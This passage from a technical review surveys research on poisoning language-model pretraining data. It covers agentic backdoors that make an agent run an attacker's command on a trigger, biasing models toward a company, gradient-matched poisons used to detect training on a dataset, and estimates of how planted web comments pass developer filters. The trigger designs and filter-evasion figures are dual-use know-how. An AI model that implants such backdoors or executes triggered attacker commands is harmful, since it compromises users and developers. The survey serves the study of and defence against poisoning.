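Hu, Hu and colleagues ran a harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained three models from random weights on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. All the poisons were in the pretraining data, and the agents then went through clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

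Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which can appear in a user's own request. Poisons made up 0.1% of the pretraining text. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the command, measured after all the post-training.

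| Model size | Name in a file path | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. An agent that produced the command in about 8% of attempts on every prompt would score 92.7% on this measure. The measure still makes sense for an attacker who gets many chances and needs only one success. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and clean models never did.

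These figures are for documents that describe the link between trigger and command in prose, like a technical manual. Hu and colleagues also tried example conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. These reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger and the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training easily overwrites conversational patterns but not stated facts. This can't be true of every behaviour, since Zhang and colleagues also used example conversations and their gibberish backdoor survived.

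Tests before post-training would have missed most of the danger. The attack's success rate was low in the pretrained models, which had not yet learned the agent's conversation format, and rose when supervised fine-tuning taught them that format. Preference training then changed the rate little, and reinforcement learning lowered it only modestly in some cases.

### Constant number or constant share

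The 250-document result doesn't carry over to this more complicated behaviour. Hu and colleagues reduced the poison for the largest model to 2,500 documents, using the rare-character trigger. After post-training, the command appeared within 32 attempts for 1.4% of prompts, compared with 0.8% at an intermediate poison level and 20.0% in a matching run with 200 times as much poison. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the low ones are uncertain, but they are far below the near-certain success of the gibberish attack.

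The number of documents is a poor unit for comparing the two studies because the documents differed in length. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. With similar amounts of text, the 250-document attack made models of every size produce gibberish, while the 2,500-document attack almost failed. The 2,500-document attack had to teach a specific action that would persist through post-training, and the experiments don't show how much each of these requirements added to the difficulty.

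These results are compatible with the finding that adding clean data barely weakens a backdoor. Hu and colleagues kept the amount of training text fixed, so the number and share of poisoned examples fell together. Their results suggest that the number an attacker needs depends strongly on the behaviour being implanted, even if only weakly on the size of the dataset.

### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

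In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite for a different kind of poison. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations and safety examples.

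Before fine-tuning, the bias was about equally strong at every model size. After fine-tuning, around 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million parameters or more. Zhang and colleagues had found that larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating attack but saw no clear pattern for the other three attacks.

The trigger may be one reason for the disagreement. Clean conversations rarely contain an attacker's trigger, so a model has few chances to unlearn its response to it during post-training. A preference for one company over another affects ordinary answers, which post-training changes more directly, and a larger model may learn more from the same conversations. The studies also differ in their measures, training data and range of model sizes, so testing this explanation would require giving the same models both kinds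 of poison.

### Teaching a sequence that is absent from the text

If a poison contains the response an attacker wants, a developer can block that response by stopping the model from repeating its training data word for word. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) therefore used gradient matching to teach a model a response that appears nowhere in the training text. The aim was protective. Someone who publishes a dataset could add such poisons, then query a company's model to check whether the company had trained on the data.

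The secret is a prompt of 256 random tokens and a response of one to ten random tokens. It corresponds to the mislabelled target in Witches' Brew, and the poisons are other texts whose gradients are similar to the secret's.

Text makes the optimisation harder because tokens are discrete. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the gradients align better, but can't change a token slightly. The tokeniser used by Bouaziz and colleagues, which divides text into tokens, has a vocabulary of 49,136, so a 256-token poison has about $10^{1201}$ possible versions, far too many to search.

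They get round this by giving each position in the poison a set of probabilities $\pi_{i,v}$ over all the tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. A language model turns every token into a vector $E_v$ before processing it, so the attacker can feed it a weighted average of these vectors,

$$\bar e_i=\sum_v \pi_{i,v}\,E_v$$

in place of the vector for one actual token. The probabilities can change by small amounts, which makes ordinary gradient steps possible. A technique called Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise during this process in a way that imitates drawing real tokens but still allows derivatives. After 200 steps, the attacker draws an actual token for each position. The resulting text may match the secret's gradient less well than the averages did, a loss that image attacks largely avoid because rounding a pixel value changes it very little.

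The published version of *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) matches the sum of the poisons' gradients to the secret's gradient, as Witches' Brew does. The 2025 version matched each poison's gradient separately.

### How well the secret takes hold

Bouaziz and colleagues made the poisons using one trained model and tested them on others trained from different random weights. The models had 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on 5 to 10 billion tokens. Less than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned, and scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

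A secret token counted as learned if it was among the model's most likely next tokens, usually the top 20. A random token has about a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20. The p-value was the probability that a model that had never seen the poisons would do at least as well.

For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, with four secrets of five tokens each, the p-value was about $10^{-55}$. This shows that the poisons had an effect, but it doesn't directly measure how completely the model learned the secrets. By the formula, a p-value this small corresponds to about 17 of the 20 secret tokens being among the model's top 20 or so predictions. That is strong evidence that the dataset was used, though it doesn't mean that the model would write out the whole response by itself.

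The same calculation weakens some of the other comparisons. Bouaziz and colleagues made poisons on surrogate models of three sizes and tested them on a 135-million-parameter victim, using four secrets with one-token responses. The p-values were about $8\times10^{-4}$ for poisons from the smallest model, $2\times10^{-7}$ for the middle one and $3\times10^{-11}$ for the largest. These values correspond to the victim learning one, two and three of the four secrets. Three experiments with four secrets each are weak evidence that larger surrogates make better poisons, though they may well do so.

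On the 360-million-parameter model, with 0.003% of the tokens poisoned, gradient matching reached a p-value of about $10^{-14}$. A simpler method, which places pairs of tokens from the prompt and the response in otherwise random text, reached $10^{-4}$ at best. Writing the whole secret into the training data worked better than either. Gradient matching is therefore useful for text mainly when the attacker has to hide the response.

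It doesn't hide the poisons themselves, which read as jumbled fragments of English. A standard quality filter classified all of them as low quality. The 2025 version also assumes that the attacker knows the victim's tokeniser and leaves the effect of post-training to future work.

### Getting past the developer's filters

Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would reach a training set. They simulated this on saved web pages instead of posting anything. About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections, and the software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Filters for format, language and quality then let through 5.5% of the pages that remained:

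$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

So about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, and an attacker would have to try around 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation.

The calculation may make the attack look easier than it is. It assumes the attacker can post on every page with a comment section, though some sites require an account. The figure of 250 also comes from poisons averaging 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 comments would contain only about a thirtieth as much poisoned text.

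Some developers also use another language model to rewrite web pages before training on them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the gibberish and prompt-repeating poisons but preserved about two thirds of the claims that favoured one company. Rewriting would therefore stop the backdoor that best survived post-training in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but would let through much of the ordinary-looking text that biases a model without a trigger.
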